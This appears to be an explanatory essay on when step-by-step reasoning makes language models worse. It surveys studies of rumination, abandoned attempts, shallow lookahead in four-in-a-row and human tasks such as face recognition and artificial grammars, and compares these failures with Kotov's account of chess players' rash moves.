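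The remaining 8-point gap doesn't show that the shift caused the error, because a model may change strategy when its first attempt is already going wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers asked the 1.5B model each question again with an instruction to reconsider and think step by step. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 answers changed from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong, whereas random changes would have left average accuracy the same. So reconsidering can help a model that rarely gains from changing course on its own, at least when the model is small and its first answers are often wrong.

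### Going back over old ground

Models also return to ideas they have already examined. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) divided 400 of R1's traces into stages. R1 typically restates the problem, breaks it down and reaches a first answer, then reconsiders that answer in a series of cycles. In some cycles it tries a new approach and follows it to the end. In others it drops a new approach almost at once, or re-examines an old one, which the researchers call rumination.

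One of the problems is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. R1 treats the three as a block and multiplies the 120 arrangements of the block and the other five people by the 6 orders within the block, which gives the correct answer, 720. It then fixes Pierre's seat, puts Rosa and Thomas on either side of him and gets 240. In its thirteenth cycle, it gets 240 again and writes a question about which answer is right. In the eighteenth, it starts a formula and abandons it, and in the twentieth it arrives at 480.

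The second method counts only the seatings in which Pierre is in the middle. He could also sit at either end of the trio, and each of those cases adds another 240, for a total of 720. R1's trace included both results and the observation that they disagreed. But the model kept recalculating instead of looking for the missing cases, so more tokens would help only if it used them differently.

Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination by how often R1 repeated the same five-word sequences and how varied its vocabulary was. R1 repeated itself more on harder mathematics problems, but across different kinds of task, longer traces did not necessarily contain more rumination.

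*Know When to Stop* looked for simpler warning signs in the wording of its 960 traces from the small Nemotron model. Phrases that mark an abandoned approach appeared 4.1 to 4.3 times as often per trace when the answer was wrong, but wrong traces are also longer. Among traces of similar length, phrases of doubt such as "hmm" and "not sure" appeared about once every 200 words whether the answer was right or wrong.

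Recalculation was better at distinguishing wrong traces from right ones. In the shortest fifth of the traces, the model recomputed numbers it already had 14.6 times per 100 words in wrong traces, compared with 4.9 times in right ones. The difference held in every length group except the longest. This makes recalculation a warning sign independent of length, but the comparisons mix easy and hard problems, so they don't show that it causes the error.

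### What failed attempts leave behind

To control for differences between questions, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten models and compared each trace with the others on the same question. Shorter traces were generally more accurate, as were traces with a smaller share of review, meaning text that checks or restates earlier work without advancing the reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, and did better on mathematics when it reviewed more.

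A third measure, the share of a trace's steps that belonged to abandoned attempts, was more consistent than the other two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of its steps and marked the abandoned ones. A larger share predicted errors for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Choosing the answer with the smallest share from 64 samples per AIME 2025 problem gave accuracy about 5 to 13 points higher than choosing at random.

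Picking good traces doesn't show what made them good, so the researchers also edited traces. They took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, cut each one off at the end of a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They compared these continuations with ones where they had first deleted the branch or replaced it with a short summary. The table shows the percentage of continuations that ended in a correct answer.

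| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

This is the best evidence that bad search causes errors. The question stays the same, but the model does worse when its context includes a failed attempt it has already abandoned. In three of the four rows, replacing the attempt with a summary worked almost as well as deleting it, so most of the harm came from the full text and little came from the information that the approach had failed.

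The experiment has two gaps. Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer, but in a successful trace, a failed attempt may have helped by ruling out a bad idea. They also did not test deleting an equally long passage of sound reasoning, so part of the gain may come from going back to an earlier point, before whatever misled the model.

The result also gives some support to the view that long deliberation itself causes errors, because a longer trace can contain more failed attempts. But it suggests a different remedy, since a model that could discard its failed attempts might be able to keep thinking without making more errors.

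### Training a model to search better

*Know When to Stop* tested whether training can improve the search without shortening it. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalises every token of a wrong response equally, including the part where the model found the right answer before abandoning it. The paper's method, DASH, splits a trace wherever the model writes an answer. It rewards the segments that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. The reward shrinks each time the model confirms the same right answer.

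Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 59.5% with DASH and 58.1% with the same reinforcement learning but no DASH. The traces were almost exactly the same length, but the DASH model abandoned an approach 41% less often and wrote phrases such as "that's not possible" 13% more often. In one geometry problem, the DASH model identified a distance as impossible, traced this to a mistake about how two circles touch, and solved the problem. A model trained without DASH tried eight sets of substitutions and ran out of tokens.

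Accuracy can therefore improve with no change in length, as the third explanation predicts. However, the gain was small and uneven, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

### Early mistakes and lasting uncertainty

A penalty on switching helps only if the model is on a good path when the penalty applies. If the model has settled on a wrong method, it needs to switch. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tried to tell these situations apart using only the probabilities a model gives to its tokens.

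One study measured how uncertain a model was over the first 128 tokens, the first 256 and so on up to 2,048, then tested which stretch's uncertainty best predicted a wrong answer. If an early stretch predicted failure better than the whole trace, the study called the pattern committed failure, since the model seemed to have settled on a wrong path early. If the whole trace predicted failure best, it called the pattern persistent uncertainty.

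Of 23 combinations of model and test, 14 fitted committed failure and nine fitted persistent uncertainty. GPT-OSS-20B fell into both groups, with committed failure on MATH-500 and persistent uncertainty on GPQA Diamond.

The evidence for early commitment is weaker than these counts suggest. The early stretch predicted failure better than the whole trace by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. All 14 cases went in the predicted direction, but they were selected for doing so. The early stretch was also chosen as the best of several, which favours early commitment by chance. Predicting failure from early uncertainty also does not show which answer the model held at that point.

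*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracked which answer a model favoured as it reasoned through multiple-choice questions about images that it ultimately got wrong. With no reasoning, the model slightly favoured the right option on average. A quarter of the way through the trace, it favoured the wrong one, and the remaining three quarters never reversed that preference.

### Search trees from a board game

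In a board game, researchers can see much more precisely what a model considered and whether it used the results. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Models are less likely to rely on memory in this game than in chess or Go, which are very common in training data.

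Fourteen of the models, counting two effort settings of GPT-OSS-120B separately, showed their full reasoning, which gave 9,696 traces from 1,092 games. GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree, with the moves the model considered playing at the first level, the opponent's replies at the second, and so on. On 140 traces that a person had also transcribed, GPT-5's tree was identical to the person's 75% of the time and usually only slightly different otherwise.

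Models that built larger trees won more games. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-120B, which built larger trees and won more at high effort than at medium. The weights were the same at both settings, so the extra thinking probably caused the improvement, despite any flaws in the search.

The trees were shallow, with the deepest line in a trace averaging between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model. For people playing the same game, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) estimated a depth of 4 to 6 moves, which rose with expertise. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a person's search tree can't be read directly and the human figure comes from fitting a mathematical model to the moves people played.

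The number of first moves a model considered (its breadth) predicted its win rate. Once Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth, depth did not improve the prediction. They tested too few models to rule out a modest benefit from depth.

### How the models chose their moves

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the models used the results of their search. They scored positions with a simple formula, $h(s)$, which counts features such as pieces near the centre and unblocked lines of two or three. They compared four rules for choosing a move from these scores. An invented example shows how the rules differ.

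| Square | In the trace? | Score at first sight | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 | -3 |
| B | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| C | No | 6 | Not examined |

- The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores every empty square at first sight. It favours C.
- The myopic rule scores only the moves in the trace, also at first sight. It favours A.
- The full-tree rule follows each line to its end and assumes that both sides play their best moves. It favours B, because A has a strong reply.
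- The discount rule mixes the last two. After the model's own move, a position is worth

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

where $s'$ runs over the positions after each reply in the trace, and $\gamma$ is the weight on looking ahead. A is worth $5-8\gamma$ and B is worth $3-\gamma$, so this rule favours A when $\gamma$ is below about 0.29 and B when it is above.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two rules was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When Chen and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ to the data, it was near zero for every model. In the example, such a model would write down the reply that refutes A and then play A anyway.

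The result depends somewhat on the scoring formula. With a more general formula, $\gamma$ was still zero for ten of the models, but it was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. At least these models may have made some use of lookahead.

The researchers tested cause and effect by deleting paragraphs from the traces of three models and having each model choose again. They always deleted the paragraphs that stated the final decision, so that the model could not copy it.

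| What the researchers also removed | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| All analysis of the largest rejected branch | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| All analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The same, except paragraphs that mention only the model's own first moves | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs about the opponent's replies | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The analysis of the chosen move clearly matters, but the part that looks ahead seems to add almost nothing. However, a paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict that the model reached by looking ahead, such as that a square looks strong. Restoring that paragraph would restore the result of the deeper search without the search itself. The experiment therefore shows that the deeper lines are unnecessary once the shallow paragraphs are present, but not that they never influenced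 the model.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might not use its own lookahead. It may be unable to carry values back up the search tree when they are scattered through a long text. It may have learned to respond to visible threats instead. Or there may be good reason to give little weight to positions several moves ahead, since the model could have generated them incorrectly.

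### Rash choices, but not quite Kotov's

A choice at first sight is rash in one sense, because the model writes out what could follow from a move and then decides as if it had not. Kotov's player, by contrast, uses the calculations to reject two moves, but then plays a third without examining it.

We can't tell from the study how often models do what Kotov described. Chen and colleagues left out turns in which the chosen move was missing from the tree, which would include some of the clearest cases. Other cases would be hidden in the data because GPT-5 was instructed to count the final choice as a considered move. A square that first appears in the closing sentence therefore enters the tree alongside squares the model examined at length.

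These decisions also affect the finding that models choose among the moves they considered. The rules that use the tree did better than the no-tree rule, but the chosen move was always in the tree, so using the tree was bound to help.

Other examples come closer to Kotov's ending. QwQ made an unsupported guess after 25 thoughts about the ellipses. Wang and colleagues also mention work on radio puzzles in which models wrote "I give up" partway through and then answered wrongly. In a test from *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a model had to decide how to get to a car wash. It reasoned carefully but never settled how the car would get there, and advised walking. That answer also lacks support, but the model had not been wavering between two other answers. These are single cases and don't show how common the pattern is.

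### How to test for Kotov's pattern

Four-in-a-row is a good setting for a proper test because there are up to 36 squares to choose from and a program can score the moves. A trace would count as a case of Kotov's pattern if it met all of these conditions:

1. The trace examines at least two moves, leaves each of them and comes back without considering any new reply.
2. The move the model finally plays first appears near the end, say in the last tenth of the trace, and gets almost no analysis.
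3. Forced choices at regular points alternate between the earlier moves and switch to the final one only at the end.

The cut-off of one tenth is arbitrary, so researchers should set it before they look at the data. They would also need to compare the quality of the final move with that of the moves the model rejected, because an unexamined move can be good.

The third condition is necessary because a model may favour a move long before its text mentions that move. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and tested which of four directions it preferred at 98,310 points in its traces. The preference changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace. In nearly all decisions where the text announced a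 choice, the preference had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found a sharper change on other tasks, often within a single step. It also came well before the end of the trace. Both results suggest that last-minute choices are unusual, though a minority of traces can end as Kotov described without being visible in an average. A grid with four directions also gives a model few options to overlook.

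Some decisions may even come before the trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's internal activity, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. When they altered that activity and the decision changed, the trace often justified the new decision. Forced choices should therefore begin before the first line of the trace.

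The measurements would separate Kotov's pattern from the other failures as follows.

| Pattern | When the final move first appears | Analysis of that move | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotov's pattern | Near the end | Almost none | Alternate between other moves, then jump |
| Early commitment | Usually early | Often long | Settle early on the final move |
| Choice at first sight | At any point | May be long, but deeper lines have no effect | May settle at any point |

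Traces that hit a token limit need to be analyzed separately, because a model that was cut off may seem undecided. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, thinking at first seemed to reduce the share of wrong answers. But most of the traces without a wrong answer had no answer at all, because a 1,024-token limit had cut them off. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit disappeared.

Researchers should also sample many traces from each position, so that difficulty can't explain differences between them. If inconclusive calculation leads to unexamined moves, these moves should be more common after long wavering than after short wavering in the same position. Researchers could start with the code and game logs that Chen and colleagues have published.

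## Whether human failures predict model failures

Looking for Kotov's pattern in traces would test one human failure in one game. Psychologists have also found whole tasks that people do worse when they deliberate, and researchers can check whether reasoning makes models worse at the same tasks. The inference from people to models has four steps:

1. People do worse at a task when they deliberate.
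2. A particular constraint, such as limited memory, causes this.
3. Models share the constraint.
4. Models will therefore also do worse at the task when they reason.

The argument from human failures to model failures is usually weakest at its third step, which assumes that the model shares the cause of the human failure. A chess player may lose track of a position because memory is limited, but a model's full trace stays available to it, so the first two steps can be true and the conclusion false. The conclusion can also be true even though the third step is false, if a model fails at the same task for a reason that doesn't apply to people.

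### Six tasks that thinking makes harder for people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, collected experiments in which thinking in words made people perform worse, sorted them into six types and adapted one of each for models. They compared the models' direct answers with their answers when told to reason step by step. Most were ordinary language models from 2024 that reasoned only when prompted to. The exception was o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model.

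They expected models to share the limits that come from language itself, and therefore to do worse on three of the tasks:

- Artificial grammar: a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. After seeing examples, people can often tell whether a new string fits without being able to say why. In some studies, though not all, they do worse when they try to put the rules into words.
- Faces: people who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it. A conference poster by Liu and colleagues explains that recognition depends on how the features relate to each other, while descriptions tend to list them one at a time.
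- Rules with exceptions: people who explain why items belong to a category look for a general rule, which makes them slower to learn the exceptions.

In the other three tasks, the human problem seemed to depend on something that differs between people and models, so they expected less harm:

- Inconsistent statements: people with no training in logic first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true, and then become worse at noticing the contradiction. Models have met a great deal of formal logic in training.
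- Tilting cups: people judge more accurately when water will reach the rim of a cup if they imagine tilting it than if they reason in words. Models probably have no such physical intuition for words to displace.
- Apartments: people saw 48 statements about four apartments for four seconds each. They chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating, plausibly because they could not remember everything. Models can reread every statement.

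The table shows the three models that took all six tests. The first figure is for direct answers and the second for answers after reasoning. All are percentages of correct answers, except in the third row, where a higher number is worse.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar (chance: 50%) | 87.5 → 64.4 | 65.9 → 67.7 | 70.7 → 62.7 |
| Faces (chance: 20%) | 64.0 → 51.2 | 97.8 → 94.8 | 44.0 → 29.6 |
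| Exceptions: passes needed to learn a list | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
| Inconsistent statements, largest set (chance: 50%) | 53.2 → 93.9 | 65.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 58.8 |
| Tilting cups (chance: 25%) | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Apartments, clearest choices (chance: 25%) | 80 → 87 | 81 → 95 | 72 → 84 |

### The three failures that carried over

For the grammar task, the researchers built 100 grammars and gave the models 15 valid strings from each. The models then judged 44 new strings, half of which had one wrong letter. Reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the smaller Llama models lost only about two points.

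On a subset of 440 problems in the paper, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, while o1-preview scored 57.7%, which is 36.3 points lower. The researchers compared two different models because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. But GPT-4o itself scored only 62.5% when it reasoned. Letting it explore several lines of reasoning raised this to 64.6%, and prompts that suggested better-suited methods did not close the gap either.

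In each of the face task's 500 problems, the model saw one face and had to choose which of five others was the same person. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so noting "short brown hair" in the reasoning trace could not identify the right one. All six models that took this test scored lower after reasoning. One model's drop could easily be due to chance, and two models scored below 20% both with and without reasoning because they often answered that every picture showed the same person.

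The task with exceptions gives the best evidence that models and people fail for the same reason. The models sorted ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess, and went through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the class for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so a model could look up the plate in its earlier feedback and copy the answer.

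GPT-4o learned the list by the second or third pass when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score the general rule gives, even after 15 passes. A strongly worded instruction to match licence plates restored its performance. So the model could do the task while reasoning, but by default it looked for a rule, as people do. The match with the human experiment is not exact, because people explained each answer after the feedback and the models reasoned before each guess.

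### The three that did not

GPT-4o did barely better than chance on inconsistent statements without reasoning, and much better with it. Llama 3.1 70B also improved, from 55.6% to 81.6% on the largest set. But Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about four to eight points worse with reasoning on the two larger sets. Knowledge of logic may explain why some models did not fail as people do, but Opus and Gemini presumably had that knowledge too.

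On the cup problems, none of the five models showed a change in accuracy larger than chance could explain. However, the test had only 100 problems, so it could have missed a moderate loss. One model's accuracy fell from 39% to 31%, and even that drop could have been due to chance.

Reasoning mostly helped the models on the apartment task. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with reasoning, but largely because it often failed to return an answer. The models were given 80 statements about each apartment, far more than the people were, but could look back at all of them. The adapted task therefore lacked the memory constraint that seemed to cause the human failure. The researchers acknowledge that an agent that had to store the statements in a limited memory might fail as people do.

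### Better than choosing tasks at random

Human failures predicted model failures on three of the six tasks. That result should be compared with results on tasks chosen some other way, because reasoning usually helps or makes little difference. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results, covering all six tasks, with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and reasoning collected by Sprague and colleagues (2025). They drew 50 of the earlier comparisons at random, 100,000 times. No draw had as large an average loss from reasoning as their own results, and only 11 had at least as many cases where reasoning hurt performance.

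This shows that the psychology literature is a good place to look for failures. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the 50 results are not independent. When eight models fail at the same grammar task, we learn more about that task than about the method of choosing it. The method selected only six tasks, and a test that resampled whole tasks would leave much more uncertainty.

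The researchers' explanations for the three misses also need a separate test. The paper presents the likely differences between people and models as expectations, but such differences are easy to find once the results are known. In a stronger test, people would record which human failures should carry over to models, and which should not, before anybody runs a model.

### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of all six tasks on models released in 2026, but several later studies test similar ideas.

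The result on exceptions has the most support. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could infer the rules of games from records of play. Some rules were ordinary and others unusual, such as a chess piece moving in a straight line and then shifting one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of the unusual chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time.

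The comparison was not a clean one. The reasoning models were different models, some of them much smaller, and GPT-4o acted as the judge in a test that it also took. The study is more useful for its account of how a trace might go wrong. Let $e_k$ be the error in the model's belief after step $k$. Then

$$e_k = (1-\gamma_k\alpha_k)\,e_{k-1} - \gamma_k\varepsilon_k$$

where $\gamma_k$ is how far the model moves its belief at that step, $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise, and $\alpha_k$ measures how well the question it asks itself bears on the problem. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and there is no noise. With good questions ($\alpha = 0.8$), five steps shrink the error to 8% of its original size. With slightly misleading ones ($\alpha = -0.2$), they increase it to 161%. In this account, a trace does harm because the model analyses the wrong thing, and greater length makes the harm worse.

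*The Curse of CoT* (2025) also found that direct answers beat reasoning when models had to learn a pattern from examples. It distinguished the rule a model stated in its trace from the pattern it could apply without stating one. When reasoning led to a correct answer, the unstated pattern had often made up for a failure of the stated rule. This happened 7.5 times as often as the reverse on one set of tasks and 3.6 times as often on another. Similarly, some people can recognise valid strings without being able to explain what makes them valid.

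Evidence from social reasoning is weaker than it looks. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. The hardest benchmark, HiToM, has questions about where one character thinks another thinks an object is, nested up to four levels deep. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. On two simpler benchmarks, effort made little difference.

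However, the researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so many of these responses may have been cut off before the answer. The cutoff could also explain why Alibaba's Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers ended its thinking earlier and made it answer. Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% with thinking off, so some reasoning seems to have helped. The human analogy does not clearly predict harm here, since a person would probably need to think carefully about a belief with four levels.

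Results on common-sense questions are also mixed. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions that should be trivial for people. In one, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model must choose whether to walk or sail there. Thinking raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3% and that of GPT-5.4 from 70.7% to 74.0%. Both models improved most on questions about social intent, but GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics.

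That loss for GPT-5.4 was only four answers out of 15, since each category has five questions and the total of 300 responses per model implies three runs of each. Tang also made no formal comparison with people. If the questions are as easy for people as intended, a search based on human failures would miss these model failures. It would probably also miss the palindromes in *SyntaxBench*. One 2026 model recognised them less well when it thought, whereas checking letter by letter should help a person.

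Repeating the original experiments has also become harder, because researchers need answers without reasoning for comparison and can't always get them. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open models still answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in the flagship models of three leading developers.

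The measured effect of reasoning depends heavily on the direct answers used for comparison. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from reasoning on competition mathematics when the direct answers came from only asking it to be brief. It gained 16.0 points when the researchers began the direct answer for it and stopped it after at most 16 tokens. Any hidden reasoning in the direct answers makes the effect of reasoning look smaller, whether it is a benefit or a harm. A new version of the six tasks would need the stricter comparison.

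### Agreement about which problems take effort

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compares the effort people and models spend on the same problems, measured by people's response times and the number of tokens in models' traces. The final version covered seven kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, simple arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and puzzles with coloured grids took the most.

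For R1, the average correlation between trace length and response time was 0.57 within a task and 0.97 across tasks. A correlation of 0.57 means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The correlation of 0.97 is based on only seven points, one for each kind of problem.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* extended the comparison to choosing the best explanation. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair and afterwards "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The participant decides whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The study compared 120 people with eight models on 160 items, after removing the effect of item length because longer items take longer to read.

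The remaining correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model prompted to think step by step, reached 0.20. R1 reached 0.33, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. The best model explained about 35% of the variation in human response times that was not due to noise.

People and models also tended to get the same items wrong. People were right on 82.5% of the items that R1 answered correctly, but on only 47.8% of those it got wrong. This is closer to evidence of a shared failure, but it does not show that thinking caused the errors. Since people scored slightly below chance on the items R1 got wrong, some of those items may be ambiguous or have a doubtful official answer.

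In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested whether a model's effort setting changes how closely it matches people. They ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of problem. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at all three settings, and the correlations within tasks were almost identical between settings.

However, the effort setting had little effect on how much the models wrote. In arithmetic, the traces were about equally long at low and high effort. Hu and Wang explain in their methods that we can learn little from an unchanged match if the setting doesn't change the length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive, leaning only slightly towards no effect. Hu and Wang suggest that training determines how a model divides its effort among problems, while the setting only limits the total. That is possible, but a stronger test would need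 a setting that changes the length.

Comparisons between easy and hard versions of arithmetic problems are better evidence that the match goes beyond general wordiness. The models wrote more for the harder version, such as a sum with three numbers instead of two, in 47 of 48 comparisons.

### Why this says little about how thinking fails

Even a perfect match in effort would not show that a model thinks for the right length of time. Hu and Wang correlate the logarithms of trace length $C$ and response time $RT$, and multiplying every trace by the same number $k$ leaves this correlation unchanged:

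$$\operatorname{Corr}(\log kC,\ \log RT) = \operatorname{Corr}(\log C,\ \log RT)$$

Suppose people take 5, 10 and 20 seconds over three problems. One model uses 100, 200 and 400 tokens on them, and another uses 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. Both models' token counts correlate perfectly with the human times, even if the second model reaches an answer to each problem within 500 tokens and later abandons two of those answers.

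People's reading difficulties can predict which sentences R1 will reason about longer, but not how long it will reason. Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 sentences that people find confusing, along with ordinary sentences for comparison. R1 wrote more about the confusing ones, but it commonly wrote about 1,000 tokens even for the ordinary ones, and sometimes about 3,000.

These correlations also compare different problems, so they don't show whether thinking longer about the same problem does harm. People and models might both spend longest on the hardest puzzle, but a person's longer attempts at it could succeed more often because they finish the work, while a model's could fail more often because it has become confused. Averages for each puzzle would hide this difference.

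Similar behaviour can come from different processes. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) distinguish the problem a system solves from the method it uses and the physical machinery that carries out the method. Two systems can solve the same problem with different methods and machinery. According to Hu and Wang, De Varda and colleagues accept this in their replies to critics. They claim only that similar problems take more effort for both people and models, not that both use the same method.

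Ku and colleagues also give an example of a constraint with no obvious human counterpart. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29. They attribute this gap, which no one would have predicted from how people count, to the model's training on text, where 30 appears more often than 29.

### Which human causes models share

The table takes the five causes from chess and adds the limits of verbal thought.

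| Human cause | Do models share it? | What this predicts | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Only if someone sets a limit | Long thinking on one question does not harm a separate one, but a limit may cut a trace off | Some cut-off traces have no answer; whether models also rush is a separate question |
| Fatigue | No, though longer text may weaken attention | A rest would not help, but shorter text might | One study fitted an error rate that rises with each step, with indirect evidence for the cause |
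| Memory | Partly: the text remains, but the model may not use it | Models should cope better with many facts, but could still lose track | Reasoning mostly helped with apartments; long sequences of swaps still caused errors |
| Fixation | Partly: earlier text keeps influencing later steps | A failed attempt should continue to do harm | Deleting a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points; a small model nearly always recovered from a false hint |
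| Limits of verbal thought | Probably, when the trace is in words | Reasoning should hurt when a pattern is hard to describe | Most 2024 models got worse at grammars, and all six tested got worse at faces |
| Poor choice of what to analyse | Yes, though not always for human reasons | Reasoning should hurt when it draws attention to the wrong rule or detail | Models missed exceptions, followed distractors, and made little use of deeper lines in four-in-a-row |

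Even where the table lists a cause shared by humans and models, the resemblance may be superficial. Fixation keeps a chess player's attention on one idea, while rejected ideas influence a model because they remain in its text. The remedies therefore differ. A player can try to look at the board afresh, while software can delete the failed attempt from the model's text.

The row on the limits of verbal thought is the hardest to judge. Most of the tested models did worse when they reasoned, even though a model that can recognise a face or string directly still has that ability while it reasons. Its trace is in words, but the computation behind each token is not. Perhaps the written reasons outweighed what the model could already recognise, as *The Curse of CoT* suggests for patterns. The tests of faces and grammars do not show whether people fail in the same way.

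### When the analogy is worth using

A much simpler prediction, that models fail on hard problems, works well for identifying which individual questions a model will miss. In the study of explanations, the share of people who got a question right had a correlation of 0.67 with the share of models that did. Anyone who knows how hard people find each question can make this prediction without a theory of deliberation.

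A task's difficulty does not predict whether reasoning will help. GPT-4o did fairly well on the artificial grammars when it answered directly, and reasoning made it much worse. On the inconsistent statements, its direct answers were close to chance, and reasoning improved them substantially. The human evidence, combined with a check of which constraints models share with people, correctly predicts both results.

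The quality of a model's direct answers also doesn't reliably predict whether reasoning will hurt. The rule that reasoning hurts when direct answers are already good, because there is little left to gain, fits GPT-4o on those two tasks. But with reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the clearest apartment choices, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 44% to 30% on faces.

The strongest rival to human failures as a predictor is the finding by Sprague and colleagues that reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbols. Applying it requires no information about people. It implies that reasoning should help models add up the merits of apartments and check statements for contradictions, but should help little with looking at cups or faces. However, it probably also implies that reasoning should help with artificial grammars, since formal rules generate the strings, and GPT-4o lost 23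 points on that task when it reasoned.

The human evidence therefore helps predict model failures when a task looks suitable for step-by-step reasoning but depends on patterns or exceptions that a verbal rule would miss. It is a poor guide when the human failure comes from tiredness or forgetting, and it does not help predict failures caused by irrelevant code or a preference for common numbers. Before relying on it for a current model, a developer would need to test the task with and without step-by-step reasoning, keeping the direct answers too short to contain reasoning.

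## Whether models decide rashly when their budget runs short

In Kotov's account, players make the sudden move when their time is running low, and grandmasters do blunder more when a deadline forces them to speed up. A language model, however, can track its elapsed time or remaining tokens only through information in its text. So whether it can speed up in response to a limit depends on the kind of limit and on what information about it appears in the text.

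### Four kinds of limit

- With a hidden cap, software stops the trace at a length the model does not know. The model can't react to such a limit, so it reasons exactly as it would have without one. The usual failure is an unfinished answer.

- With a forced answer, the result may have little support, but the haste comes from outside, because the model was reasoning at its normal pace until the cut.

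- With a stated budget, the prompt gives the limit once and the model has to keep track of how much it has used. It may run over the limit, misjudge it, or cut its reasoning too short from the start.

- With a running count, the model repeatedly sees how much remains. This is the closest equivalent of a chess clock. The model might rush as the number falls, or stop while it still has plenty left.

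Developers can combine these limits. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown shown to recent Claude models as they work. In its example, an agent with 100,000 tokens has about 95,000 left after its first round of thinking and tool use, and 81,000 after its third. The budget is advisory, and a model may exceed it to complete an action. A separate setting cuts off any single response that reaches a fixed length.

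### Right, wrong or unfinished

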